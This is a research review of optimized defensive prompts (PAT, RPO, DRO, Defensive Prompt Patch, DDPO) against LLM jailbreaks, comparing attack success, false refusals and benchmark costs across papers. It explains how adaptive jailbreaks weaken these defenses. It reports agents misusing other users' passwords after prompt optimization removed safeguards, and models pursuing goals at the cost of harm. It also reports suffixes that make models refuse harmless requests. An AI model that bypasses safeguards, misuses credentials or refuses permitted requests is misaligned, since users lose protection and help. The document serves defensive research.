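Much of the protection evidently comes from keeping the prefix secret. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate for these four methods rose from about 2% to 25% on Vicuna and from 1% to 12% on Llama-2. Both rates are still well below those without a defense.

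Optimization also mattered much more for Vicuna than for Llama-2. On Llama-2, a hand-written safety prompt reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 32.6% to 1.4%, and PAT reduced it to 0.8%. On Vicuna, the same hand-written prompt oddly left all five success rates exactly unchanged, while PAT reduced the average from 70.8% to 1.8%.

PAT barely changed these two models' general performance. On MT-Bench, Vicuna's score rose from 6.55 to 6.68 and Llama-2's from 6.75 to 6.78, and both lost 0.3 points on MMLU. These tests consist of ordinary questions, so they wouldn't reveal many refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful.

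For GCG, AutoDAN and an attack that uses harmful examples, Mo and colleagues measured success by string matching. Their list of refusal phrases includes "As an", "Hello" and "It seems", so a harmful answer containing one of these would count as a refusal. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 scored the answers, and only the top score of 10 counted as a success. These rules could make the remaining success rates too low, but they can hardly explain a fall from 79% to 1% when both figures were measured by the same rule.

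### Transfer between models

The prefix also works on models other than the one used to train it. A prefix trained on Llama-3-8B reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%. Prefixes generally worked best on the model used to train them. They transferred particularly well between Llama-2 and Llama-3, perhaps because these models have similar designs and training data.

To protect OpenAI's models, Mo and colleagues trained one prefix on the summed losses of Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. The prefix lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 42.2% to 2.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4. It reduced quality more than on the smaller models, with GPT-4's MT-Bench score falling from 9.32 to 8.77 and GPT-3.5's MMLU score from 64.6 to 60.8.

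Zhou and colleagues suspected that PAT would transfer less well to other attacks because it trains only against a GCG-style suffix. Mo and colleagues' results don't support this, since PAT cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 34% to 2%. But the two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable, because the papers used different attacking models, judges and requests. PAIR's success rate against the undefended Llama-2-7B was 60% in one paper and 4% in the other. Mo and colleagues also took both training and test requests from AdvBench, which makes their test easier than HarmBench.

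### How the two methods differ

| | RPO | PAT |
|---|---|---|
| Position | After the user's message | Before the user's message |
| Length | 20 tokens | 15 tokens |
| Attacks in training | The most effective of three, reselected every 50 steps | One suffix, updated every round |
| Harmless examples | None | 100 search questions |
| Models used for training | Llama-2-7B | The protected model, or two Vicuna models for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

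A suffix can use information from the request, but an attack earlier in the input can also alter the suffix's hidden states, which can't happen to a prefix. Neither group tested the same tokens in both positions.

Zhou and colleagues report that RPO caused no unnecessary refusals in their tests, even though harmless examples would seem important for avoiding them. However, Obidov and colleagues later found that Vicuna with an RPO suffix answered only 11.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Zhou and colleagues explain their result by saying that the suffix strengthens an existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. If so, the benefit of RPO should depend on a model's safety training, which fits the weak results on Vicuna under the hand-written jailbreak.

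Both methods select tokens without regard to readability, which can affect ordinary answers. When a user asked why cats rub against people's legs, a model with the RPO suffix began its answer with a remark about an apparent typo at the end of the message. Zhou and colleagues say this happens mainly with short requests. They suggest using the suffix only with long ones, where jailbreaks are more likely, but short harmful requests would then get no extra protection.

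Mo and colleagues suggest that an unreadable prefix may transfer better across languages than one in plain English. On GPT-3.5, their prefix reduced the success of requests in Bengali from 13% to 0%, and of requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, from 32% to 2%. They didn't compare it with a readable prefix trained in the same way. In text classification, however, Wen and colleagues found that prompts transferred better between models when the search also favoured fluent text.

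## Searching for readable safety prompts

Optimized prompts like those from RPO and PAT are hard to approve for a product because nobody can tell by reading them what else they might do. A deployer can review a plain-language prompt before release and correct it by hand later. A model is also less likely to mistake a plain-language prompt for a user's typing error and comment on it, as happened with RPO's suffix.

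When prompts are readable, a language model can also write new versions of them, and the search algorithm only has to test these and keep the better ones. If the score depends only on the protected model's answers, the search works even through an interface that doesn't expose gradients.

### Defensive Prompt Patch

*Defensive Prompt Patch* (DPP; Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the genetic algorithm behind the AutoDAN jailbreak to search for a readable defensive suffix. The researchers choose one safety prompt to start from, and GPT-4 produces a population of candidates by rewriting it several times without changing its meaning or length.

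Each candidate $d$ receives a refusal score and a helpfulness score. For a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $r$, and a harmless request $b$ with a good answer $a$, these are

$$S_D=\log p(r\mid x,d),\qquad S_H=\log p(a\mid b,d),\qquad S=\alpha S_D+\beta S_H$$

The harmful requests were 100 AdvBench instructions, with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-chat. The harmless ones were 100 questions with answers from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

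The search then repeats these steps:

1. It scores all candidates and keeps the best tenth unchanged.
2. It gives each word the average score of the candidates that contain it, and replaces words with synonyms, favouring synonyms with high scores.
3. After five rounds of word replacement, it cuts pairs of good candidates into segments and exchanges some of them. "Answer politely. Refuse harmful requests." and "Be thorough. Decline anything illegal." could become "Answer politely. Decline anything illegal." and "Be thorough. Refuse harmful requests."
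4. Occasionally, GPT-4 revises a candidate.

After 100 iterations on one pair of examples, the population moves on to the next pair, so that the final prompt suits many requests.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ don't directly express how much safety matters compared with usefulness. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers count more. If a suffix changes the log probability of every token by 0.05, the total changes by 1 for a 20-token refusal and by 10 for a 200-token answer.

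DPP also needs more access to the model than a service that returns only text provides. It computes no gradients, but its scores require the probability that the model assigns to a given answer.

### One round with three candidates

A deployer without access to probabilities can count errors instead. Suppose a search minimizes

$$L=w\cdot(\text{harmful compliance})+(1-w)\cdot(\text{false refusal})$$

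and tests three candidates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. All numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Harmful compliance | False refusal | $L$, $w=0.9$ | $L$, $w=0.5$ | $L$, $w=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Refuse any request that mentions crime or violence." | 4% | 22% | 5.8 | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| B: "Refuse to help cause harm, but answer factual questions about it." | 9% | 8% | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
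| C: "Be helpful and avoid harm." | 20% | 2% | 18.2 | 11.0 | 5.6 |

The search develops prompt A further if the weight $w$ is above about 0.74, prompt C if $w$ is below about 0.35, and prompt B in between.

With $w=0.5$, the search keeps B and uses a language model to improve it. If the new version scores 7% and 9%, its loss is 8.0 and it replaces B. But the difference is only two fewer harmful answers and one more false refusal, which could easily be chance. A search that compares hundreds of versions will find some that score well by chance, so the winner needs a new test on requests the search didn't use.

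### Results on Llama 2 and Mistral

Xiong and colleagues tested DPP on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, Base64 encoding and a prompt containing examples of harmful answers. They measured usefulness by AlpacaEval win rate. The alternatives include Self-Reminder, a single sentence telling the model to be responsible, and Goal Prioritization, a long prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness and includes examples. All figures are percentages.

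| Defense | Llama 2: attack success | Llama 2: win rate | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 81.4 | 98.5 | 90.3 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.3 | 64.8 | 48.2 | 88.8 |
| Goal Prioritization | 10.0 | 34.3 | 22.2 | 56.6 |
| RPO | 16.8 | 79.2 | – | – |
| Llama 2 default prompt | – | – | 52.7 | 85.0 |
| DRO | – | – | 28.3 | 85.1 |
| DPP | 3.8 | 83.0 | 2.0 | 75.1 |

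DPP had the lowest average attack success on both models, but it lowered Mistral's win rate by 15 points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that protecting Mistral reduces its win rate more because its safety training is weaker. But they also used different weights, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=10$ for Llama 2 and the reverse for Mistral, so the search emphasized refusal far more for Mistral.

The small gain in win rate on Llama 2 may come from longer answers. The winning suffix includes a request for a "thorough response", and long answers tend to score higher on AlpacaEval. When the researchers raised the response length from 300 to 1,000, Llama 2's win rate rose from 70.8% to 81.4%. They didn't measure refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, and the search included no such examples.

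The attack success rates come from string matching. For AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, a reply counts as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the Mistral suffix tells the model to begin some replies with those words. An answer that apologized and then gave harmful instructions would therefore count as safe. The list also includes common phrases such as "is not", but these can't have caused many errors by themselves, since 97% to 100% of these three attacks counted as successful on the undefended Mistral.

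When the attackers optimized against the suffix, the average attack success rate was 15.9% on Llama 2 (four attacks) and 46.9% on Mistral (six attacks). PAIR and TAP each succeeded about 84% of the time on Mistral. With the best alternative defenses, the averages were higher, at 24.1% on Llama 2 and 62.7% on Mistral.

Xiong and colleagues also ran the search from three starting prompts placed before the request and three placed after it, all on Llama 2. An adaptive GCG attack succeeded 57% of the time against the prefixes and 15% against the suffixes. The prefixes and suffixes also differed in wording, but every suffix did better than every prefix, so position probably mattered.

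### What the wording reveals

The best suffix for Llama 2 reads, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." It doesn't mention safety. A reviewer would think it was a request to be helpful and would be unlikely to guess that average attack success fell from 51.5% to 3.8% with it. Perhaps any polite sentence placed after the attack would disrupt it, but the researchers didn't test another one, so it is unknown how much the specific wording matters.

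For Mistral, the search produced "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." Taken literally, this has nothing to do with jailbreaks. Repeated synonym replacement may have turned something like "harmful content" into "defective components", because the search scores prompts only by their effect, not their meaning. Reading the prompt is still useful, because a company that sells machine parts would see that customers with faulty products might get an apology instead of help.

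Another suffix for Llama 2 is easier to understand: "Remember, you must stay alert, Llama-2, and avoid producing harmful or misleading content!" It closely resembles Self-Reminder and probably started from it. Its average attack success rate was 2.5%, compared with 6.3% for Self-Reminder, and its win rate was 70.7%, compared with 64.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded about equally often against both, at 23.9% and 24.1%. In this case the search seems to have improved the wording without adding protection against an informed attacker.

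*Defensive Prompt Patch* measures interpretability by perplexity, calculated with GPT-4. The best Llama 2 suffix scored 57, and RPO's scored 8,781. Self-Reminder scored 298 although anyone can understand it, so perplexity shows how predictable a text is, not whether it explains its effect. The conference version of the paper (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) replaced "interpretable" in the title with "generalizable".

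A prompt's wording is a better guide to its effect when a person chose it for its meaning. The Refuse prompts of Gupta and Tanwisuth, for example, made models refuse more readily. An automatic search won't necessarily preserve this link between meaning and effect unless someone builds it into the score or checks each edit.

### Safety prompts that language models revise

In DPP, GPT-4 rewrites candidate prompts without seeing where they failed. A reflective optimizer instead gives a language model examples of errors and has it correct the prompt. *SafeEvolve* (2026) does this for the safety prompt of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The rewriting model receives the current prompt, failures sorted by type, and cases where the agent recovered. It is instructed to make the agent more resistant to malicious users and hostile text in its environment, while preserving permitted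 tasks and avoiding broad refusal. It returns the new prompt with a rationale, the expected effects on safety and usefulness, and a note for undoing the change. Reviewers can read the rationale for each edit, but it may not be the real reason the edit works.

*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) has a model that processes images condense its experience into guidelines of at most 50 words. The model's instructions include an example guideline against suggesting running or jumping indoors, because people could get hurt. Such a rule could also discourage the model from answering questions about a gym. The evaluation gives one point to a refusal without a correct reason and four to one that accurately explains the danger.

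Other methods change what the algorithm optimizes. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning that continues during use, and tests it on GPT-4, OLMo 2 and Llama 3. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) evolves rules for editing the characters of the user's request and leaves the safety prompt unchanged. The same rule works on several models without retraining.

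A model's safety training can interfere with such a search. Xiong and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-chat often refused to improve a defensive prompt when they tried Self-Reminder's optimization procedure.

The search also needs harmless requests that are difficult enough to expose false refusals. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) finds them with an evolutionary algorithm that rewrites harmless instructions to make models as likely as possible to refuse. One example is a recipe for a "dangerous cake" that could "explode with flavour". Training models on these instructions reduced false refusals by 14% or 40%, depending on the training method, even with a system prompt that encouraged refusal. The reductions were larger without that prompt.

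### Optimizing for task success

Many developers optimize system prompts to make an agent complete more tasks, without scoring safety. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) examines how this affects safety rules in the prompt. The agent in the study had notes with login details for several apps, and in some tasks a note contained another user's password. Four safeguards, such as labelling each note with its owner and checking a password against the user's own, were meant to prevent misuse. These safeguards govern an agent's actions, so the results apply only indirectly to prompts about refusal.

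In three runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, the reflective optimizer GEPA kept a rewrite if it beat the previous version on four tasks, then returned the version that did best on 27 others. Success on those 27 tasks rose by up to 22 percentage points, but much of that improvement was evidently luck, since the final prompts solved 35% to 45% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

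All three final prompts kept the credential rules word for word, and DeepSeek misused no passwords with them. But two of the prompts had gained an instruction elsewhere to log in with the stored credentials. When a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used these two prompts, it misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 runs with the original prompt. Because there were only three optimization runs and few cases of harm, So and colleagues call this a case study.

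A larger set of experiments shows how such damage can go unnoticed. At each step the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard, and the optimizer kept the deletion if the agent solved more tasks in a batch of 40. Because several safeguards blocked the same harm, a deletion caused new harm in only 1.6% of runs while another safeguard still worked, and a check of four risky tasks would detect it about 6% of the time. Yet five of six prompts ended up without adequate protection.

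Requiring a statistically significant improvement prevented the deletion of safeguards when they reduced the agent's task success only slightly, but not when they reduced it a lot. In a second environment, where the agent deleted old files, the researchers made one safeguard lower task success by 15 percentage points. All six prompts kept the safeguard when tested on batches of 20 tasks, but none did with batches of 40, because the larger test could detect the real gain from deleting it.

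The deletions in these experiments were deliberate, so the results don't show how often ordinary optimizers remove safeguards. The harm after switching models was also mostly limited to weak models. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary password tasks, and the difference nearly vanished in two stronger models.

An optimizer could also raise a prompt's score by adding a harmful instruction. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave models one extra instruction, to achieve their goal because "nothing else matters". The instruction lowered a Gemini model's harm-avoidance score by 55 points and often made models pursue their goals more consistently. It didn't come from an optimizer, but a search that rewards only task success could favour one like it. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025), an attacker who replaced the optimizer's feedback with a harmfulness score obtained a system prompt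 that told the model to help regardless of safety.

So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first restored the safety text after every rewrite. In four runs where a language model edited the prompt freely, the agent then caused no harm with DeepSeek and caused harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. However, one final prompt contained a new tip, outside the protected text, that discouraged extra account checks. The second remedy accepted an edit only if the agent stayed safe after losing any one of the remaining safeguards. This kept all six prompts protected in the password tasks, but it requires 30 more test runs for every safeguard. It also missed edits that weakened a safeguard's wording without deleting it.

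## How optimized prompts fare in later tests

Most of the results for optimized safety prompts come from the researchers who invented them. Other groups have since tested some of these prompts, usually as baselines for their own new methods. In the broadest of these comparisons, Obidov and colleagues tested PAT's prefix, RPO's suffix and DRO's soft prompt alongside their own method, DDPO, which computes a new vector for each request.

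They used five open models from 2023 and 2024 and nine types of attack, with 230 prompts per type. One type is plain harmful requests, six use an algorithm to search for strings of tokens, and the other two are PAIR and human-written jailbreaks. They also measured how many of 500 borderline harmless requests each model answered helpfully. In one of these requests, a student who "bombed" a test wants to apologize. Finally, they measured each model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

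Each cell below gives average attack success, borderline requests answered and MMLU accuracy, in percent.

| Model | No defense | PAT | RPO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8 / 94.5 / 65.5 | 5.7 / 75.8 / 42.8 | 2.6 / 70.6 / 47.7 | 1.6 / 92.4 / 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5 / 91.5 / 47.1 | 62.1 / 86.8 / 32.2 | 58.0 / 97.6 / 34.3 | 40.1 / 95.4 / 37.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4 / 90.9 / 54.7 | 21.3 / 79.0 / 40.6 | 3.0 / 11.8 / 26.0 | 16.2 / 85.4 / 33.9 |
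| Llama-2-7B | 9.6 / 69.4 / 50.2 | 8.7 / 68.4 / 38.1 | 3.5 / 70.0 / 39.3 | 6.1 / 76.2 / 33.9 |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 71.2 / 96.5 / 60.8 | 69.3 / 96.2 / 57.6 | 71.4 / 89.2 / 49.9 | 62.9 / 98.0 / 45.9 |

Averaged over the five models, attack success was 36.5% without a defense, 33.4% with PAT, 27.7% with RPO and 25.4% with DRO. With DDPO it was 0.8%, and no model lost more than two points on MMLU.

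Obidov and colleagues had an interest in this outcome because they were proposing a rival method, DDPO. They trained it on 50 examples of GCG and human-written jailbreaks, two of the nine attack types in the test. Five of the other seven produce strings of tokens much like GCG's, so DDPO's success against them is little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar attacks. It is unclear whether the three older methods were trained on the same examples.

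The same caution applies to other papers in this field. In the main comparisons for PAT, Defensive Prompt Patch and DDPO, the paper's own method always had the lowest average attack success rate, apart from one tie.

### The cost to ordinary use

Zhou and colleagues found that adding the RPO suffix had little effect on their models' benchmark scores. On MMLU, Vicuna-13B fell from 0.50 to 0.49 and GPT-3.5 from 0.68 to 0.66, while Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 stayed the same. All four models did slightly worse on MT-Bench, where Vicuna fell the most, from 6.57 to 5.96, and GPT-4 the least, from 9.32 to 9.20.

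In Obidov and colleagues' test, RPO reduced Vicuna-13B's MMLU accuracy from 54.7% to 26.0%. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%.

The results for the other two methods also conflict. Llama-2-7B allows the best comparison because three groups tested it. The table shows its MMLU accuracy in percent.

| Method | Tested by | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
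| RPO | Zhou and colleagues (inventors) | 46 | 46 |
| RPO | Obidov and colleagues | 50.2 | 39.3 |
| PAT | Mo and colleagues (inventors) | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| PAT | Obidov and colleagues | 50.2 | 38.1 |
| DRO | Mo and colleagues | 50.5 | 49.8 |
| DRO | Obidov and colleagues | 50.2 | 33.9 |

The two DRO results are the most informative because neither group invented DRO. Mo and colleagues had no reason to favor a competing method, and they found almost no loss on MMLU. Their starting score was nearly the same as Obidov and colleagues', so the two groups probably ran MMLU in similar ways, at least without a defense.

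PAT, RPO and DRO differ in position and in whether they use real tokens, yet all three lowered Llama-2's score by between 11 and 16 points in the later test. A shared cause in the evaluation is therefore plausible. For example, if only a bare letter counted as correct, an added prompt that changed the answer's format could make a right answer count as wrong. DDPO's vector might not have this effect. DRO's score is exactly 33.90% for both Vicuna and Llama-2, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

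Other measurements of lost performance vary just as much. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that Self-Reminder, the short hand-written safety prompt, reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on math and logic little or not at all. But when Mo and colleagues used Self-Reminder as a baseline for PAT, GPT-4's MT-Bench score fell from 9.32 to 6.28. The models and tests differ, but three points is a surprisingly large drop for a short reminder to cause.

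Alfarra and colleagues measured their own soft prompts on a smartphone and report a moderate drop in accuracy. With the total-variation loss, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 48.5% on school math problems and from 68.9% to 65.4% on IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions. With KL divergence, the scores were 45.1% and 67.7%. Drops of this size are easier to believe than no drop or the loss of a third of a model's score.

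### Borderline requests

MMLU contains few questions that sound dangerous, so it can't show whether a prompt causes false refusals. The later results on borderline requests partly support the inventors' claims. Llama-2 answered 70.0% of these requests with RPO and 69.4% without a defense, which fits Zhou and colleagues' claim that the suffix causes no unnecessary refusals. Zheng and colleagues designed DRO to avoid false refusals, and it evidently did on this measure, since the five models answered an average of 89.5% with it and 88.5% without a defense.

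RPO's result on Vicuna is very different. Attacks succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but the model answered only 11.8% of the borderline requests. If every failure to answer counts as a refusal, discriminability fell from about 1.7 to 0.7, so the suffix made Vicuna much worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests.

However, Vicuna may not have refused all these requests. A model that writes nonsense would also give few harmful or helpful answers and score near chance on MMLU. Reading a sample of Vicuna's answers would show which happened.

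### Conflicting results under attack

Zheng and colleagues tested DRO on OpenChat-3.5-1210, which Obidov and colleagues later used too. When Zheng and colleagues added GCG suffixes to AdvBench requests, the model complied with 67% without a safety prompt and 4% with DRO. In the test by Obidov and colleagues, GCG succeeded 69.1% of the time without a defense and 58.3% with DRO.

The two groups' results also differ for plain harmful requests, where DRO reduced compliance from 78% to 1% in Zheng and colleagues' test but only from 62.9% to 24.4% in Obidov and colleagues'. These requests contain no jailbreak, so differences in the attacks can't fully explain the conflicting results.

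PAT's results conflict too. On Llama-2-7B, Mo and colleagues found that PAT reduced GCG's success rate from 36% to 0% and PAIR's from 60% to 1%. Obidov and colleagues found that GCG's rate fell only from 12.0% to 9.6% with PAT, while PAIR's rose from 3.8% to 5.2%. The two groups' results differ even on the undefended model. Mo and colleagues' 60% for PAIR is the outlier, since Zhou and colleagues measured 4% and 9.4% in two tests of PAIR.

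RPO protected Vicuna much better in the later test than in the JailbreakBench test by its inventors, Zhou and colleagues. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 13.5% of the time in the later test, compared with 70% in the earlier one, and PAIR succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 16%. So the later results aren't worse for every competing method. The differences suggest that the two groups used different suffixes, or used the same one differently.

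### Possible causes

On OpenChat, the GCG suffixes that Zheng and colleagues transferred from Llama-2-chat reduced compliance from 78% to 67%, so they did not work as an attack on that model. Obidov and colleagues don't state whether they optimized their strings separately for each model, or whether the defenses were in place during optimization. If the defenses were in place, the attacks were adaptive, and a 58% success rate against DRO is less surprising.

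One pattern in their results fits this explanation. Without a defense, a string-searching attack called GBDA succeeded on OpenChat 55.4% of the time, less often than plain requests (62.9%). With DRO, GBDA succeeded 65.2% of the time and plain requests only 24.4%. Strings optimized against the defended model could cancel most of the prompt's effect, but the pattern could also arise if the attack types used different harmful requests. Running the same strings on the same requests, with and without DRO, would separate the two explanations.

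DRO starts from a written safety prompt. In Zheng and colleagues' GCG test on OpenChat, the Llama 2 default prompt reduced compliance to 2% before any training, so DRO's 4% was no improvement. Their other two written prompts also worked well on this model, at least on plain questions. The choice among the three is therefore unlikely to explain a rate of 58%, but starting from random vectors might. Testing the untrained prompt under Obidov and colleagues' attacks would show whether the problem began before or during training.

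A defensive suffix can go at the end of the user's message or after the marker that closes it, and the two positions aren't equivalent. Zhou and colleagues describe their suffix both as coming after the user's input and as part of the system prompt, so its intended position is open to interpretation. A suffix in an unusual position could plausibly disrupt Vicuna's answers. Obidov and colleagues have released their code, so if it includes the baselines, anyone can check where they placed the prompts.

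Zheng and colleagues used Llama Guard to identify harmful answers, while Obidov and colleagues don't name their judge. Even if Llama Guard missed the same share of successful jailbreaks in the first test as in Chao and colleagues' comparison with human experts, DRO's true rate there would be only about 10%, still far below 58%. The judge could matter more for PAT, because Mo and colleagues used string matching for some attacks. Giving the same saved answers to several judges would show how much the choice of judge matters, without new attacks.

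**Retraining.** Zhou and colleagues trained their suffix for Vicuna on Llama-2-7B. If Obidov and colleagues trained a new one on Vicuna, RPO's objective would not have discouraged a suffix that makes the model refuse everything, because RPO uses no harmless examples. This would explain both the stronger protection and the 11.8%. For DRO, retraining on jailbreak prompts would break the careful matching of harmful and harmless questions. Poorly matched questions lowered general quality only moderately in Zheng and colleagues' own test, so this could explain some of the damage to general ability but probably not all of it.

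*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) instead tested a fixed RPO suffix, without tuning it, on diffusion language models, which gradually fill in a whole passage rather than writing strictly from left to right. A poor result would show that the suffix doesn't transfer to a very different kind of model, but not that RPO fails when someone trains a suffix for that model. A baseline labelled "RPO" can therefore mean either a particular suffix or the procedure for finding one.

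The undefended success rates in the later table apparently come from a different sample of prompts, so small differences, such as OpenChat's 71.2% without a defense and 71.4% with RPO, mean little. The different sample can't explain gaps of 50 points.

### Models with little safety training

Obidov and colleagues conclude that fixed prompts are ineffective on weakly aligned models (those with little safety training). The pattern is clearest with RPO, which removed over 60% of successful attacks on Llama-2 and Llama-3, but about 3% on DeepSeek and none on OpenChat. One would expect this if a safety prompt draws on refusal that the model has already learned, as Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest.

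The results for OpenChat by type of attack are more complicated. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Defense | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 69.1 | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| PAT | 25.7 | 64.8 | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| RPO | 35.2 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| DRO | 24.4 | 58.3 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| DDPO | 1.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

All three fixed prompts cut compliance with plain harmful requests by roughly half or more. OpenChat had evidently learned to refuse to some extent, and the prompts could elicit these refusals until a jailbreak was added. The problem may be that weak safety training produces refusals that are easy to override.

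A vector trained to trigger a standard refusal and inserted deep in the network could probably make even a model with very little safety training produce that refusal. DDPO's low rates therefore don't show that the model already had a strong tendency to refuse.

A fixed prompt can also protect a weakly trained model if researchers optimize the prompt on that model. Defensive Prompt Patch did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, although adaptive attacks undid much of the gain. So "ineffective" is too strong a description of fixed prompts in general. It better describes RPO's suffix, which Zhou and colleagues trained on a model that already refused almost everything.

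### Attackers who know the prompt

Zhou and colleagues also tested RPO against attackers who could optimize against the suffix. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20%, and GCG's from 0% to 1%. On Llama-2-7B, both attacks stayed at 0%, but they had rarely succeeded even without a defense. Zhou and colleagues report that 500 steps of GCG generally couldn't overcome the suffix, and that PAIR sometimes got the model to agree to a request without producing anything harmful.

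These increases are small. Adaptive attacks were far more effective against PAT, with GCG and PAIR each gaining at least 20 points on Vicuna-7B. RPO's training repeatedly generates new attacks against the current suffix, but this may not explain the difference, because PAT also trains against an attack that adapts. The attacks on RPO may also have been too weak. They used the usual settings, but a determined attacker can run more steps, try more rewrites or design a new attack for the specific defense.

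*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including defenses that rely on prompts.

The low success rates in Zhou and colleagues' adaptive test therefore measure only how often two particular attacks worked. A deployer can't use them to estimate how often a determined attacker would break the suffix.

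### Tests on newer models

DRO has the most encouraging retest on a model from 2025. In Dherin and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 3 1B, DRO's best soft prompt beat the one from their own competing method. This is fairly strong support because it comes from a rival's test, but the test used plain requests, so it doesn't show whether the protection survives a jailbreak. In the HiRoute paper, however, DRO did not improve discriminability.

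In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several defenses against nine jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. How well a defense worked depended heavily on the model and the attack, and defenses could make a model refuse many more harmless requests, become less useful and answer more slowly. They also found that newer models are still not robust to jailbreaks despite better safety training, so a good defense can still help.

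They argue that researchers should measure how much safety a defense adds to a model, as well as how many attacks succeed with the defense in place. On Llama-3-8B, RPO cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.8% to 2.6%, so its suffix stopped only about 4 in every 100 attacks. It also made the model fail to answer about 24 more of every 100 borderline requests. DRO stopped about 5 in every 100 attacks and made the model fail to answer only 2 more of every 100 borderline requests. DRO therefore looks far better by this standard, provided the disputed loss of 18 points on MMLU comes from the way the test was run.

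Even an accurate attack success rate can miss much of the harm an agent does. Mia and colleagues checked the agent's plans, memory and tool use as well as its final response, and found that the first three could remain unsafe when the response was harmless. For example, an agent could decline in its last message after saving a malicious instruction that affects a later task. The tests of PAT, RPO and DRO described here covered only the text of the answer, so they wouldn't detect this.
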